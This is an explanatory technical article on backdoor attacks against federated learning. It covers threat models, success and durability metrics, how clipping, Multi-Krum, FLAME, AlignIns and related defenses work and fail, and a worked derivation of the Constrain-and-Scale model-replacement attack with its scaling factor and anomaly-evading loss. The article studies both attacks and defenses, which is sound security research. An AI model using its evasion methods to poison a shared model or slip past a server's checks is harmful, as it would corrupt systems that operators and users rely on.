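# Backdoor attacks on federated learning: how six attacks work and how defenses fare against them

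## Federated training, backdoors and how attacks are measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each client, which may be a phone, hospital or company, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Google for phones, because typed messages and photos are useful training data that people would rather not upload. Google has since adopted it for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for Siri, according to *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022).

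The server sees neither the data nor the training, so it cannot directly verify that a client trained honestly. An attacker who controls a client can send back a change to the model that plants a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The model works normally on all other inputs.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round t the server holds the global model G(t), which is in effect a long list of numbers, the model's weights. It picks some clients at random and sends each of them a copy. Every selected client then trains its copy for a few passes over its own data and arrives at a local model. It subtracts the global model from the local one and sends the difference, its update, to the server. The server adds up the updates, scales the sum and adds the result to the global model. In the notation of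 Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the last step is

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G(t))

Here n is the number of all clients, the sum runs over the m clients selected in this round, L_i is the local model of client i, and η (eta) is the global learning rate, which sets how far the model moves. If η equals n/m, the factor in front of the sum becomes 1/m and the server adds the plain average of the updates, which is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. With a smaller η, the model moves only part of the way towards the average of the local models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used n = 100, m = 10 and η = 1 in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Each update therefore counted for one hundredth, and the global model moved a tenth of the way towards the average.

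McMahan and colleagues weighted each client by the number of examples it holds. Many security papers drop the weights because a malicious client could exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defenses.

Clients' data usually differ from one another. If each client held a random sample of the same population, the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed), and the training loss on one client's data would on average equal the loss over all clients' data. When the data are non-IID, as with text typed by different phone users, the loss on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how clients' data may differ in labels, features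 or quantity. Experimenters mostly simulate these differences by dividing a standard dataset among clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. A small Dirichlet parameter gives each client an uneven mix of classes, and a large one gives nearly equal mixes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set it to 0.9, Dao and colleagues to 0.5, and some papers go down to 0.2. Other datasets are already divided, such as handwriting sorted by writer or Reddit posts sorted by user.

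This unevenness complicates defense because honest updates vary widely when the data are non-IID. A server that rejected every outlying update would also exclude honest clients whose unusual data the training was meant to include.

### Triggers

The trigger is whatever in the input activates the backdoor. The simplest kind is a pixel pattern, a small patch that the attacker adds to an image. The attacker needs access to images both during training and when they want the model to fail.

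If the trigger is a natural feature, nobody has to edit the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained models to classify cars as birds if the car was green, had a racing stripe or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. Anybody who photographs a green car then sets off the backdoor, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more. In text, the trigger can be a phrase. Their keyboard model suggests "delicious" after the words "pasta from Astoria is". They call both kinds of backdoor semantic and consider them more dangerous than backdoors whose trigger must be edited into the image. They argue that an attacker who can edit the image at test time hardly needs a backdoor, since small computed changes to an image can often make even an unpoisoned model misclassify it.

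The choice of trigger also affects how long a backdoor survives. The striped wall worked better than the green cars, probably because green cars resemble images that honest clients hold. In both cases, though, the data split gave every image with the backdoor feature to the attacker. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) let honest clients keep correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs, which makes the attacker's task harder and seems more realistic.

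### What the attacker controls

Most papers share a threat model in which the attacker completely controls one or more clients, including their data, training procedure, and submitted weights, and can change these from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's aggregation rule or the honest clients. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) also studies a weaker attacker who can replace the client's data but must train on them in the standard way. This weaker attack is called data poisoning, while tampering with the training or the submitted update is called model poisoning.

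The papers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's anomaly detector, following the old cryptographic principle that a defense should not depend on secrecy. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. *BackFed* therefore provides less evidence than its breadth suggests about adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts with the defense in mind.

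The papers also disagree about how many devices the attacker controls. Zhang and colleagues consider attackers who hold less than 1% of the devices, whereas Dao and colleagues give the attacker 10%. Sun and colleagues note that a realistic phone deployment may have ten million clients or more, of which 100 to 1,000 take part in a round. Ten percent of those clients would be at least a million compromised phones, whereas in a consortium of ten hospitals it would be a single dishonest member. In Sun and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened as the malicious share fell below 1%.

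### Why a poisoned update fades

The obvious attack is to add triggered inputs with false labels to a client's data, train as usual and submit the result. A lone attacker gains little from this. Suppose the backdoor requires a certain weight to rise by 1. With the CIFAR-10 settings above, the attacker's update raises it by 0.01, and the other nine updates of the round may lower it.

Whatever part of the attack reaches the global model then erodes. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a toy case in which the attacker's model differs from the global model in only one weight. Once the attacker has left, any honest update may push this weight back if the main task also uses it. The change is therefore less likely to survive with each further round.

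Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues support this. Data poisoning by one client in one round failed to introduce the backdoor. With a pixel pattern as the trigger and "bird" as the target label, the success rate stayed at 10%, the share of birds in the dataset. Over repeated rounds, an attacker who controlled 20% of the clients and only poisoned data did about as well as one who controlled 1% and also scaled up the update to replace the global model.

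Plain averaging, however, is poor protection against an attacker who controls many clients over many rounds. In *BackFed*, a tenth of the clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples whenever the server selected them, without scaling up their updates. After 300 rounds, the global model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 58.2% of images carrying a fixed pixel pattern.

An attacker with fewer resources has to solve three problems. First, the backdoor must survive when the server averages the attacker's update with the others. Scaling up the update achieves this, but an update a hundred times its natural length is conspicuous. The second problem is therefore getting the update past any checks the server runs. Third, the backdoor must persist through later training by honest clients.

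### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the attacker's target class that the model assigns to that class. If inputs from the target class were included, a clean and perfectly accurate CIFAR-10 model would score 10% on a bird backdoor by recognizing birds. Tests of semantic backdoors can also use few distinct images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured theirs on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs.

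Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. It is meaningful only when compared with an unattacked model's accuracy, because a next-word predictor that is right 19% of the time may be working normally.

Durability is how long the backdoor keeps working after the last malicious update. Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as

l = max { t : α(θ_t, D) > κ }

where t counts rounds from the attacker's departure, θ_t is the global model in round t, D is the poisoned test data, α gives the model's accuracy at producing the attacker's labels on D, and κ is a threshold, normally 50%. So l is the last round in which the backdoor still works more than half the time. In words, they describe it as the first round in which success drops below the threshold. The two versions agree, give or take a round, only if success falls steadily, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw CIFAR-10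 backdoors dip and then recover.

A backdoor with a high success rate during the attack may still fade quickly once the attack stops. For example, two hypothetical backdoors, A and B, might both hold an ASR of 96% while their attackers submit a fresh poisoned update in every round. Without those updates, A would lose half of its remaining ASR each round and B would lose 1% of its, but this difference is hidden until the attackers stop. A then falls to 48% after one round and 12% after three, while B stays above 50% for 64 rounds.

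In *BackFed*, under trimmed mean, a rule by which the server discards the most extreme values of each weight before averaging, the fixed-pattern backdoor reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.6% over the last 30 rounds of the attack and then lasted 20 rounds. Under plain averaging, it reached only 58.2% but lasted 263 rounds. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) call success under continued poisoning "exposure" and success that remains after poisoning stops "persistence". Of the 19 studies of coordinated multi-client backdoors they reviewed, 12 report no period of purely honest training, so their results cannot support a claim about durability.

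Lifespan also has flaws. A backdoor whose success rate stays at 47% indefinitely gets a lifespan of zero. Lifespan also depends on the server's learning rate. Dao and colleagues found that a low rate slows both the planting of a backdoor and its removal, so lifespans from papers with different rates are hard to compare. They tracked backdoors for only 300 rounds after the attack, so their top score of 299 means "at least 299".

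### Which rounds the attacker gets

In a real deployment, the server picks clients at random, so an attacker has to wait to be selected. The number of malicious clients in a round follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 clients picked per round, the average is one attacker per round, though about a third of the rounds have none. In a network of ten million phones with 1,000 picked per round, a single attacker is selected about once every 10,000 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say models usually converge in fewer rounds than that, but deployed models keep training after they converge, so the attacker may still be selected.

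Many experiments don't make the attacker wait to be selected. Some use a single-shot attack, in which each attacker submits one scaled update in a round the experimenter chooses. Others repeat the attack at a fixed frequency, with one attacker in every f-th round. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) argues that this schedule is a valid substitute for random selection, with lower variance, as long as attackers are rare and never appear in the same round. Sun and colleagues tested both random selection and a fixed schedule and found similar results, with a slight advantage for the fixed schedule.

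Forced selection, which puts the attackers into every round of the attack, is a stronger assumption. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) states that it requires an adversary with enough compromised clients that the server always picks some of them. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) calls long runs of consecutive selections rare in practice and instead spreads the attack over random rounds, such as 100 of the first 500 on CIFAR-10. Even then, it chose the number of rounds so that the baseline attack would have some success. Results under forced selection are best read as an upper bound on what the same attackers would achieve if they were selected by chance.

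### Secure aggregation

Updates can reveal the data used to compute them. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model with one input per word, where the non-zero entries of an update can show exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that goes back to *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates, not any individual update.

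FedAvg needs only the sum, so training works as before, but the server can no longer notice a strange update or trace it to a client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the protocol therefore makes their attack easier. Even limiting the length of each update becomes difficult, because every client would have to prove that its hidden update is within the limit. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient proofs of this kind as an open research problem. Norm clipping, Multi-Krum, FLAME and AlignIns, the defenses tested most often against the six attacks below, all work on individual updates. Tests of them therefore assume that the server can read every client's update, including whatever it reveals about that client's data.

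## What the server checks: clipping, Multi-Krum, FLAME and AlignIns

A server that can read every client's update still can't test for a backdoor directly, because it doesn't have the clients' data or know the trigger. It can only measure the updates themselves: how long each one is, how far it lies from the others, which way it points and which of its entries are positive or negative. The defenses below use different combinations of these measurements, and an attacker can still manipulate any property the server does not measure.

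To see how these defenses differ, suppose six clients each send an update of two numbers, one for each weight in the model. Five clients are honest, and the sixth sends either a large malicious update or a small one. The backdoor works only if the second weight falls, while honest training raises it slightly.

| Client | Update | Length | Angle from the first axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.02 | 11.3° |
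| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 6.3° |
| 3 | (1.1, 0.3) | 1.14 | 15.3° |
| 4 | (1.0, 0.02) | 1.00 | 1.1° |
| 5 | (1.2, 0.1) | 1.20 | 4.8° |
| 6, large attack | (10, −8) | 12.81 | −38.7° |
| 6, small attack | (0.95, −0.05) | 0.95 | −3.0° |

The honest updates average (1.04, 0.144). If the server averages all six updates, it gets (2.53, −1.21) under the large attack and (1.025, 0.112) under the small one. This example uses two dimensions only to illustrate the arithmetic, since a real update has millions of entries and no single entry represents the backdoor.

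In this section, n is the number of updates the server receives in one round, and f is the number of those that are malicious. The update from client i is Δ_i, and its length ‖Δ_i‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### Norm clipping with noise

Norm clipping limits length and nothing else. The server picks a bound M and replaces each update by

Δ_i / max(1, ‖Δ_i‖/M)

The server leaves an update unchanged if its length is at most M, and scales a longer one down to length M without changing its direction. Sun and colleagues started from a cruder rule, under which the server ignores every update longer than M. They assumed that the attacker knows M and always stays within it, so both rules accept the attacker's updates unchanged.

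With M = 1.25, all five honest updates in the example pass unchanged. The large malicious update shrinks to (0.98, −0.78), and the average of all six becomes (1.03, −0.01). Clipping removes most of the damage, but the one malicious client in six still cancels the increase in the second weight that all five honest updates share. The small malicious update passes unchanged because it is shorter than four of the five honest ones.

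Whether clipping stops the attack depends on M. In Sun and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, about 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds. Setting M to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but setting it to 5 did not stop it. The server averaged 30 clients per round, so the attacker multiplied its update by 30 to offset the averaging. With M at 3, the attacker's local model could therefore move only 0.1 from the global model before scaling.

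After clipping, the server often adds noise, a small random number from a Gaussian distribution, to every weight. This combination comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the outcome of a computation hardly depends on any one contribution. The guarantee usually requires a lot of noise, but Sun and colleagues wanted only to disturb the backdoor, so they added little and called the method "weak" differential privacy. With the clipping bound at 5, the noise weakened the attack further without hurting the main task much. Their text gives 0.025 as the variance of the noise, while their plot gives it as the standard deviation. If the text is right, the standard deviation is about six times larger than the plot shows.

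They offer no method for choosing either number. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) also shows on three datasets that honest updates get shorter as training proceeds, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds lets the attacker's updates exceed honest ones by a growing margin.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum compares the updates with one another. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed it for "Byzantine" participants, the usual term in distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way at all. The conference version of the paper is *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). The server gives each update a score,

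s(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖²

where the sum runs over the n−f−2 updates nearest to Δ_i. It then uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

The server must sum distances only to near neighbors. If it summed the distances to all other updates, the update nearest the overall average would get the lowest score. Two attackers could exploit this together. One would send an enormous update that drags the average far from the honest clients, and the other would send that average and get the lowest score. When the sum includes only the nearest n−f−2 updates, the enormous update doesn't count toward any other update's score.

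In the example, n = 6 and f = 1, so each score is the sum of three squared distances. For client 1, these are 0.02 to client 2, 0.02 to client 3 and 0.0324 to client 4, so its score is 0.0724.

| Client | Score under the large attack | Score under the small attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 6 (malicious) | 436.5 | 0.097 |

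Krum picks client 1 under the large attack and client 4 under the small one, and both are honest. But it discards every other client's update, so most servers would use Multi-Krum instead, which averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, the server drops only the update with the highest score. Under the large attack this is the malicious update, so the server recovers the honest average exactly.

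Under the small attack, client 3 has the worst score and is removed, although it is honest. The malicious update has the fourth-best score and stays in. The average is now (1.01, 0.074), with a lower second entry than the 0.112 from plain averaging. The defense has helped the attacker by removing the update that pushed that entry hardest in the opposite direction. With m = 3, the server would have excluded the malicious update, but also two honest ones.

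"Multi-Krum" covers two procedures. The preprint by Blanchard and colleagues has the server pick the best update, remove it, score the remaining ones afresh and repeat this until it has m updates. Their guarantee for it requires n − m > 2f + 2, which would allow only m = 1 in the example. Taking the m best from a single round of scoring is cheaper, and they mentioned it as an alternative whose resilience they had not proved. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define Multi-Krum in this second way, as does the example above. (They count one more neighbor in the score, which would not change which client the server drops here.)

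They also give bounds on how far the rule can go wrong. Their robustness coefficient κ* is the worst possible value of

‖output − honest average‖² / (average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average)

For m = n − f, they show that κ* is at most

(n−f)/(n−2f) · ( √((n−2f)/(n−f)) + √(2f/(n−f)) + f/(n−f) )²

and, if n > 3f, at least 4f/(n−2f). For six clients and one attacker, this puts κ* between 1 and 3.73. The honest updates in the example have an average squared distance of 0.0197 from their mean, so Multi-Krum's output can lie at most √(3.73 × 0.0197) ≈ 0.27 away from the honest average. Under the small attack it lies 0.08 away, well within the bound. Yet a shift of 0.27 would be enough to turn the second weight's 0.144 negative. The theorem limits the size of the error and leaves its direction open. This is sufficient to show that training still converges, which was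 the original purpose of Krum, but a backdoor may need only a small error in the right direction.

### FLAME

FLAME, by Nguyen and colleagues, combines three defenses, each meant for a different kind of poisoned model. The server filters by angle to catch models that point in an unusual direction, clips to limit those that point in a normal direction but are unusually long, and adds noise to counter those that are normal in both respects.

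It begins with the cosine distance between every pair of clients,

c_ij = 1 − ⟨Δ_i, Δ_j⟩ / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖Δ_j‖)

where ⟨Δ_i, Δ_j⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The distance is 0 for two updates that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Scaling an update up or down doesn't change it.

The paper is ambiguous about what goes into this formula. The text refers to model updates, but the printed algorithm compares the clients' whole local models. The choice matters because adding each of two updates of length 1, at right angles to each other, to a global model of length 100 gives models less than one degree apart. *FLAIRS* (2023), a hardware implementation of FLAME, uses the clients' updates, as does the example here.

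The server then groups the updates with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that links the closest points first and looks for regions of even density. FLAME sets the minimum cluster size to n/2 + 1, so there can be at most one cluster. The server rejects every update outside it, however many different backdoors those updates contain. Earlier defenses sorted updates into exactly two groups and discarded the smaller one, so they threw out honest updates even when no client was malicious. An attacker could also defeat them by having some clients send random decoys, which formed the smaller group and left the poisoned updates with the honest ones in the larger group.

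Next the server measures the length of every update, including the rejected ones, and takes the median as the clipping bound S_t for the round. As long as more than half of the clients are honest, the attacker cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest lengths. It also follows those lengths down as training proceeds. The server clips the L admitted updates to S_t, averages them and adds the average to the global model. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to every weight with the standard deviation

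σ = λ · S_t, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Here ε and δ are the parameters of differential privacy. In practice λ was 0.001 for images and word prediction and 0.01 for network intrusion detection.

In the example, the minimum cluster size is four. The large malicious update is almost 40 degrees from the nearest honest one, while the five honest updates are within about 14 degrees of one another, so the server keeps only those five. Under the small attack, two groups are big enough to qualify, and both include the malicious update: all six clients, or clients 2, 4 and 5 plus the attacker. If the server keeps the tighter group, it drops clients 1 and 3, the second entry of the average falls to 0.04 after clipping, and only the noise is left to counter the backdoor.

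The weakest part of the argument is the claim about what noise can do. Nguyen and colleagues offer a theorem that a model with enough noise is free of backdoors. It relies on differential privacy, under which replacing honest data with poisoned data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus δ. For image classification they set ε to 3,705. A factor of e^3705 rules out nothing, so the theorem gives no usable protection at this setting. They also note that their proof of why filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed covers only linear models, and that the question is open for deep networks even without federated learning.

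A rough calculation also suggests that FLAME's noise is too small to outweigh the attacker's step. The CIFAR-10 model has about 2.7 million weights. Adding noise of 0.001 · S_t to each weight produces a vector about 1.6 times as long as S_t, but it points in a random direction, and its typical size along any particular direction is only 0.001 · S_t. One poisoned update of length S_t, averaged with 99 others, moves the model by 0.01 · S_t in the attacker's direction, which is ten times as much. The noise may still disturb the backdoor in other ways, but only experiments can show whether it does. In one experiment on network traffic, noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor, while 0.01 was enough after filtering and clipping.

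### AlignIns

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, observe that careful attackers keep their updates at an ordinary length. They also distrust angles between pairs of clients' updates, because honest updates point in many directions when data are non-IID, and a cosine over millions of entries can hide a difference in a few important ones. Their defense, AlignIns, therefore compares each update with two common references.

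The first reference is the global model G itself. The temporal direction alignment (TDA) of client i is the cosine

TDA_i = ⟨Δ_i, G⟩ / (‖Δ_i‖ ‖G‖)

For the second reference, the server checks whether more client updates raise or lower each weight and records the majority direction as that weight's principal sign. It then takes the k entries of each update that are largest in absolute value and computes the share whose sign matches the principal sign. This share is the masked principal sign alignment (MPSA). By default, k is 30% of the number of weights. The server masks the other entries because most entries of an update are tiny, and the sign of a tiny entry is close to random.

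To turn the two values into a decision, the server compares each of them with those of the other clients. For a value x_i it computes

MZ_i = (x_i − median) / standard deviation

with the median and standard deviation taken over all clients in the round. It keeps an update only if both scores lie between −1 and 1, the default radii. It then clips the survivors to their median length and averages them.

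AlignIns and FLAME set the bound differently in this last step. FLAME takes the median over all updates, including the rejected ones, so that honest values still determine the bound if the filter has removed honest clients by mistake. AlignIns takes the median over only the updates that passed the filter, because Xu and colleagues argue that honest updates are then more likely to determine it.

In the example, the vote is positive for both weights. If the server checks the signs of both entries, every honest client matches the vote on both and scores 1. The malicious client scores 0.5 in either version of the attack, because its second entry is negative. This score is 2.7 standard deviations below the median, so the server rejects the update. The sign check therefore catches the small attack, which had passed clipping, Multi-Krum and FLAME's filter.

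But if client 4 had sent (1.0, −0.02) instead of (1.0, 0.02), a negligible change, the server would have rejected that honest client too. The mask prevents such mistakes, but in this example it also removes the entry that exposes the attack. Thirty percent of two entries is 0.6. If the server rounds this up to one, it checks only the largest entry of each update, which is always the positive first entry, and both malicious updates pass. So MPSA's ability to detect a real backdoor depends on whether the attacker's changes are among the largest entries of the update.

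TDA requires a global model, so suppose it points along the first axis. The server then rejects the large malicious update, whose cosine with the model is 0.78, compared with at least 0.96 for the honest updates. Under the small attack, the malicious update has a cosine of 0.999 and passes, but the server rejects honest clients 1 and 3, whose cosines are 1.2 and 2.4 standard deviations below the median. All six cosines are above 0.96, but the server divides each deviation from the median by the standard deviation of that round's cosines, so even a small difference can lead to rejection when the cosines are close together.

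A radius of 1 is strict. If honest clients' values followed a normal distribution, about 32% of them would lie more than one standard deviation from the center, and each of the two tests would reject those clients even in a round without an attacker. This lowers accuracy only slightly when the clients have similar data. On IID CIFAR-10 without an attack, clean accuracy was 88.64%, compared with 89.47% for plain averaging. Accuracy drops more if the rejected clients hold data that no other client has.

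### RFA, FoolsGold and FLTrust

These three rules reweight or replace the average, and they appear in many of the experiments on the six attacks.

Under RFA, the server takes the geometric median of the contributions, which is the point z with the smallest total distance Σ ‖z − Δ_i‖ to all of them (notation from *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, 2023). Because the distances are not squared, a faraway update has no more influence than a near one. Under the large attack in the example, the geometric median is about (1.05, 0.12), close to the honest average. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (2023) quotes a general bound. If a share α < 1/2 of the clients is malicious and no honest update is longer than r, the geometric median is no longer than 2(1−α)/(1−2α) · r. That is 2.5r for one attacker among six clients and 6r if 40% of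 the clients are malicious. Like Multi-Krum's guarantee, this bound limits the length of the result but not its direction.

FoolsGold treats similarity between clients as a sign of attack, whereas Krum treats it as a sign of honesty. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the totals by cosine similarity. The more closely a client resembles its nearest match, the less weight it gets, because attackers who share a goal should resemble each other more than honest clients with different data do. This logic can favor a lone attacker, which has no accomplice to resemble. In the first round of the example, the five honest updates are nearly parallel and the large malicious one stands apart, so the server should trust the attacker most. FoolsGold therefore suits federations in which honest data vary a great deal and several attackers push the same backdoor.

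In FLTrust, the server trains a reference update on a small clean dataset of its own. It weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference, gives no weight to updates with negative similarity, and scales every client's update to the length of the reference. Honest clients then don't need to be in the majority. But someone has to collect clean data that represent the clients' data, and federated learning exists largely because such data are hard to get.

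### What the rules take for granted

Apart from FLTrust and, in part, FoolsGold, these defenses need an honest majority. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious clients and n is the total, and FLAME requires that fewer than half of the clients be malicious. The proof for AlignIns covers only cases where fewer than a third are malicious. These limits apply to the clients selected in each round, not to the whole population. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random each round, Krum can tolerate at most three attackers in a round, but four or more will be selected in about one round in 120. Over 300 rounds, the guarantee will probably fail two or three times. One such round may be enough to plant a backdoor, though it may not last.

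For Krum, the server also needs f, which in practice it must guess. If the guess is too low, each score includes more neighbors, and distant malicious updates can again inflate honest clients' scores. If the guess is too high by k, Multi-Krum with m = n − f discards k more honest clients in every round.

The rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues model them as independent draws from one distribution around the true gradient g, the direction in which the overall loss changes fastest. This is the IID case. Their guarantee requires that

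η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖

where √d · σ is the typical distance of an honest vector from g and η is a factor that grows with n and f. For six clients and one attacker, η is 4.1, so the honest vectors may scatter by up to about a quarter of the length of g. For 100 clients and 20 attackers η is 36, and the permitted scatter shrinks to a thirty-sixth. As training converges, g itself approaches zero and the condition fails, however similar the clients are. Blanchard and colleagues say openly that attackers can then use the natural noise in the honest vectors to bias the server's choice. The proof also concerns clients that send a single gradient, whereas in federated averaging they train for several passes before they report, which gives their models more time to drift apart.

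FLAME's filter can separate malicious updates from honest ones only if they differ from the honest ones more than the honest ones differ from each other. FLAME claims to need no assumption about how the data are distributed, but this is true only in the sense that the algorithm runs on any data. FLAME acknowledges that a poisoned update resembling the honest ones will pass the filter, and it relies on clipping and noise for that case. For AlignIns, the bound on the server's error grows with the variation among the honest clients' data.

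No aggregation rule can remove this dependence entirely. Bareilles and colleagues show that κ* is at least f/(n−2f) for every rule. With 20 clients and four attackers, the squared error in the worst case is therefore at least a third of the honest clients' variance. An attacker has less room when the honest clients are more alike, but federated learning then also gains less from including them all.

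### Inspecting updates under secure aggregation

The server must also be able to see individual updates, or at least compute with them, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. This conflict is less severe for clipping than for some other rules. If each client proved that its hidden update is no longer than M, the server would need to see only the sum of the updates. Sun and colleagues suggest Bulletproofs, short proofs that a hidden number lies within a given range, as a possible building block.

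Krum and FLAME compare clients' updates with each other. For 100 updates there are 4,950 pairs, and none of their distances can be recovered from the sum of the updates. AlignIns needs the signs and largest entries of every update, and FLTrust needs a cosine similarity for each. RFA is a partial exception because the server can approximate its geometric median through a series of weighted averages, weighting each client by one over its distance from the current estimate. Clients could compute these weights themselves and submit only weighted updates to a secure sum, but an attacker can lie about its weight.

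Nguyen and colleagues built a private version of FLAME that still compares clients' updates. Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original and sends one part to each of two servers. Together, the servers calculate the distances, cluster and clip the updates, and compute the new global model, using a cryptographic protocol in which neither sees a complete update. To reduce overhead, Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with DBSCAN, a simpler clustering algorithm that uses one distance threshold for all clusters. This made almost no difference to accuracy in their tests.

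Splitting each update between two servers slows training. With 100 clients and a word-prediction model of about 20 million weights, one round took 22,082 seconds on the servers, or about six hours, so 300 rounds would take 77 days. Nguyen and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for phones, which are often offline anyway. The clients' privacy also depends on the two servers not colluding, since their operators could reconstruct every update by combining the two parts.

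## Constrain-and-Scale: scaling an update so that it replaces the global model

If the server gives each update a weight of one hundredth, a malicious client can multiply its update by one hundred to cancel that weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement and built their attack on it. Such a large update is easy to notice, so Constrain-and-Scale combines model replacement with a way to train the malicious model to pass the server's checks.

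### Deriving the scaling factor

The attacker starts by training a model X that performs the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants X to be the global model at the end of the round, so it sets G(t+1) = X in the averaging formula:

X = G + (η/n) Σ (L_i − G)

One of the m terms in the sum is the attacker's own. If L̃ is the model that the attacker submits and H is the sum of the honest clients' updates, then

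L̃ = (n/η)(X − G) + G − H

The attacker cannot see H, but it can usually ignore it. Once the global model has nearly converged, honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, and they roughly cancel. Without H, the formula becomes

L̃ ≈ γ(X − G) + G, where γ = n/η

Suppose the model has a single weight, with G = 0.50, X = 0.52, n = 100 and η = 1, so γ = 100, and the honest updates add up to zero. The attacker scales its update from 0.02 to 2.00 and submits a weight of 2.50. The server subtracts 0.50 and adds one hundredth of the difference to the old weight, which gives 0.52. Without scaling, the new weight would be only 0.5002. If the honest updates added up to 0.1 instead, the new weight would be 0.521, which is still close to the target because the server also divides the honest updates by 100.

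Clipping prevents most of this change. If the server limits every update to a length of 0.05, the attacker's update shrinks from 2.00 to 0.05 and moves the weight only to 0.5005. The attacker would need 40 such updates to reach 0.52, and honest clients could push the weight back in the meantime.

The factor γ depends on the total number of clients and the global learning rate, which the attacker may not know. In that case, the attacker can start with a small γ, raise it each round and test how well the backdoor works in the global model it receives. γ doesn't have to be exact. On a word-prediction task where n/η was 100, smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not break the global model. If the server selects several of the attacker's clients in one round, they divide the scaled update among themselves.

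### The constrained loss and train-and-scale

An honest client trains its model to minimize a classification loss, which measures how badly the model labels the client's data. The attacker minimizes a different quantity:

L_model = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

Here L_class is the classification loss on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, so a model must do well on both to keep it low. L_ano measures how anomalous the model would look to the server, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker starts from the global model, replaces some examples in each training batch with backdoor examples and trains on this combined loss. Training stops early if the loss on the backdoor examples falls below a threshold. The attacker then scales up the resulting update.

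The anomaly term, L_ano, can represent whatever the server measures. If the server measures distances, L_ano can be the distance between the attacker's model and the global one. If it measures angles, L_ano can be 1 − cos(X, G). In the one-weight example, suppose L_class is (x − 0.52)² and L_ano is (x − 0.50)². With α = 1 the attacker's weight ends up at 0.52, and with α = 0.5 it ends up at 0.51. The lower α reduces the scaled update from 2.00 to 1.00, but the attacker's weight also moves only half as far toward the backdoor value of 0.52.

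The attacker computes L_ano before scaling the model, so it doesn't reflect that scaling multiplies the update's length by γ without changing its direction. To pass a length check with bound S, the attacker must either keep the unscaled update shorter than S/γ or use a smaller γ.

For servers that check only length, Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose a simpler variant, train-and-scale. The attacker trains without the anomaly term until the model converges, and then picks the factor that brings the update exactly to the bound:

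γ = S / ‖X − G‖

With S = 0.05 in the example, γ is 2.5 and the attacker submits 0.55. The global weight moves to 0.5005, as it did when the server clipped the larger update. A server that rejects long updates would have discarded the larger update, but it accepts this one, so the attacker still gains a small step. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that train-and-scale works better than the constrained loss against length checks, because unconstrained training enlarges the weights that matter most to the backdoor. Against more sophisticated checks, the constrained loss gave higher backdoor accuracy.

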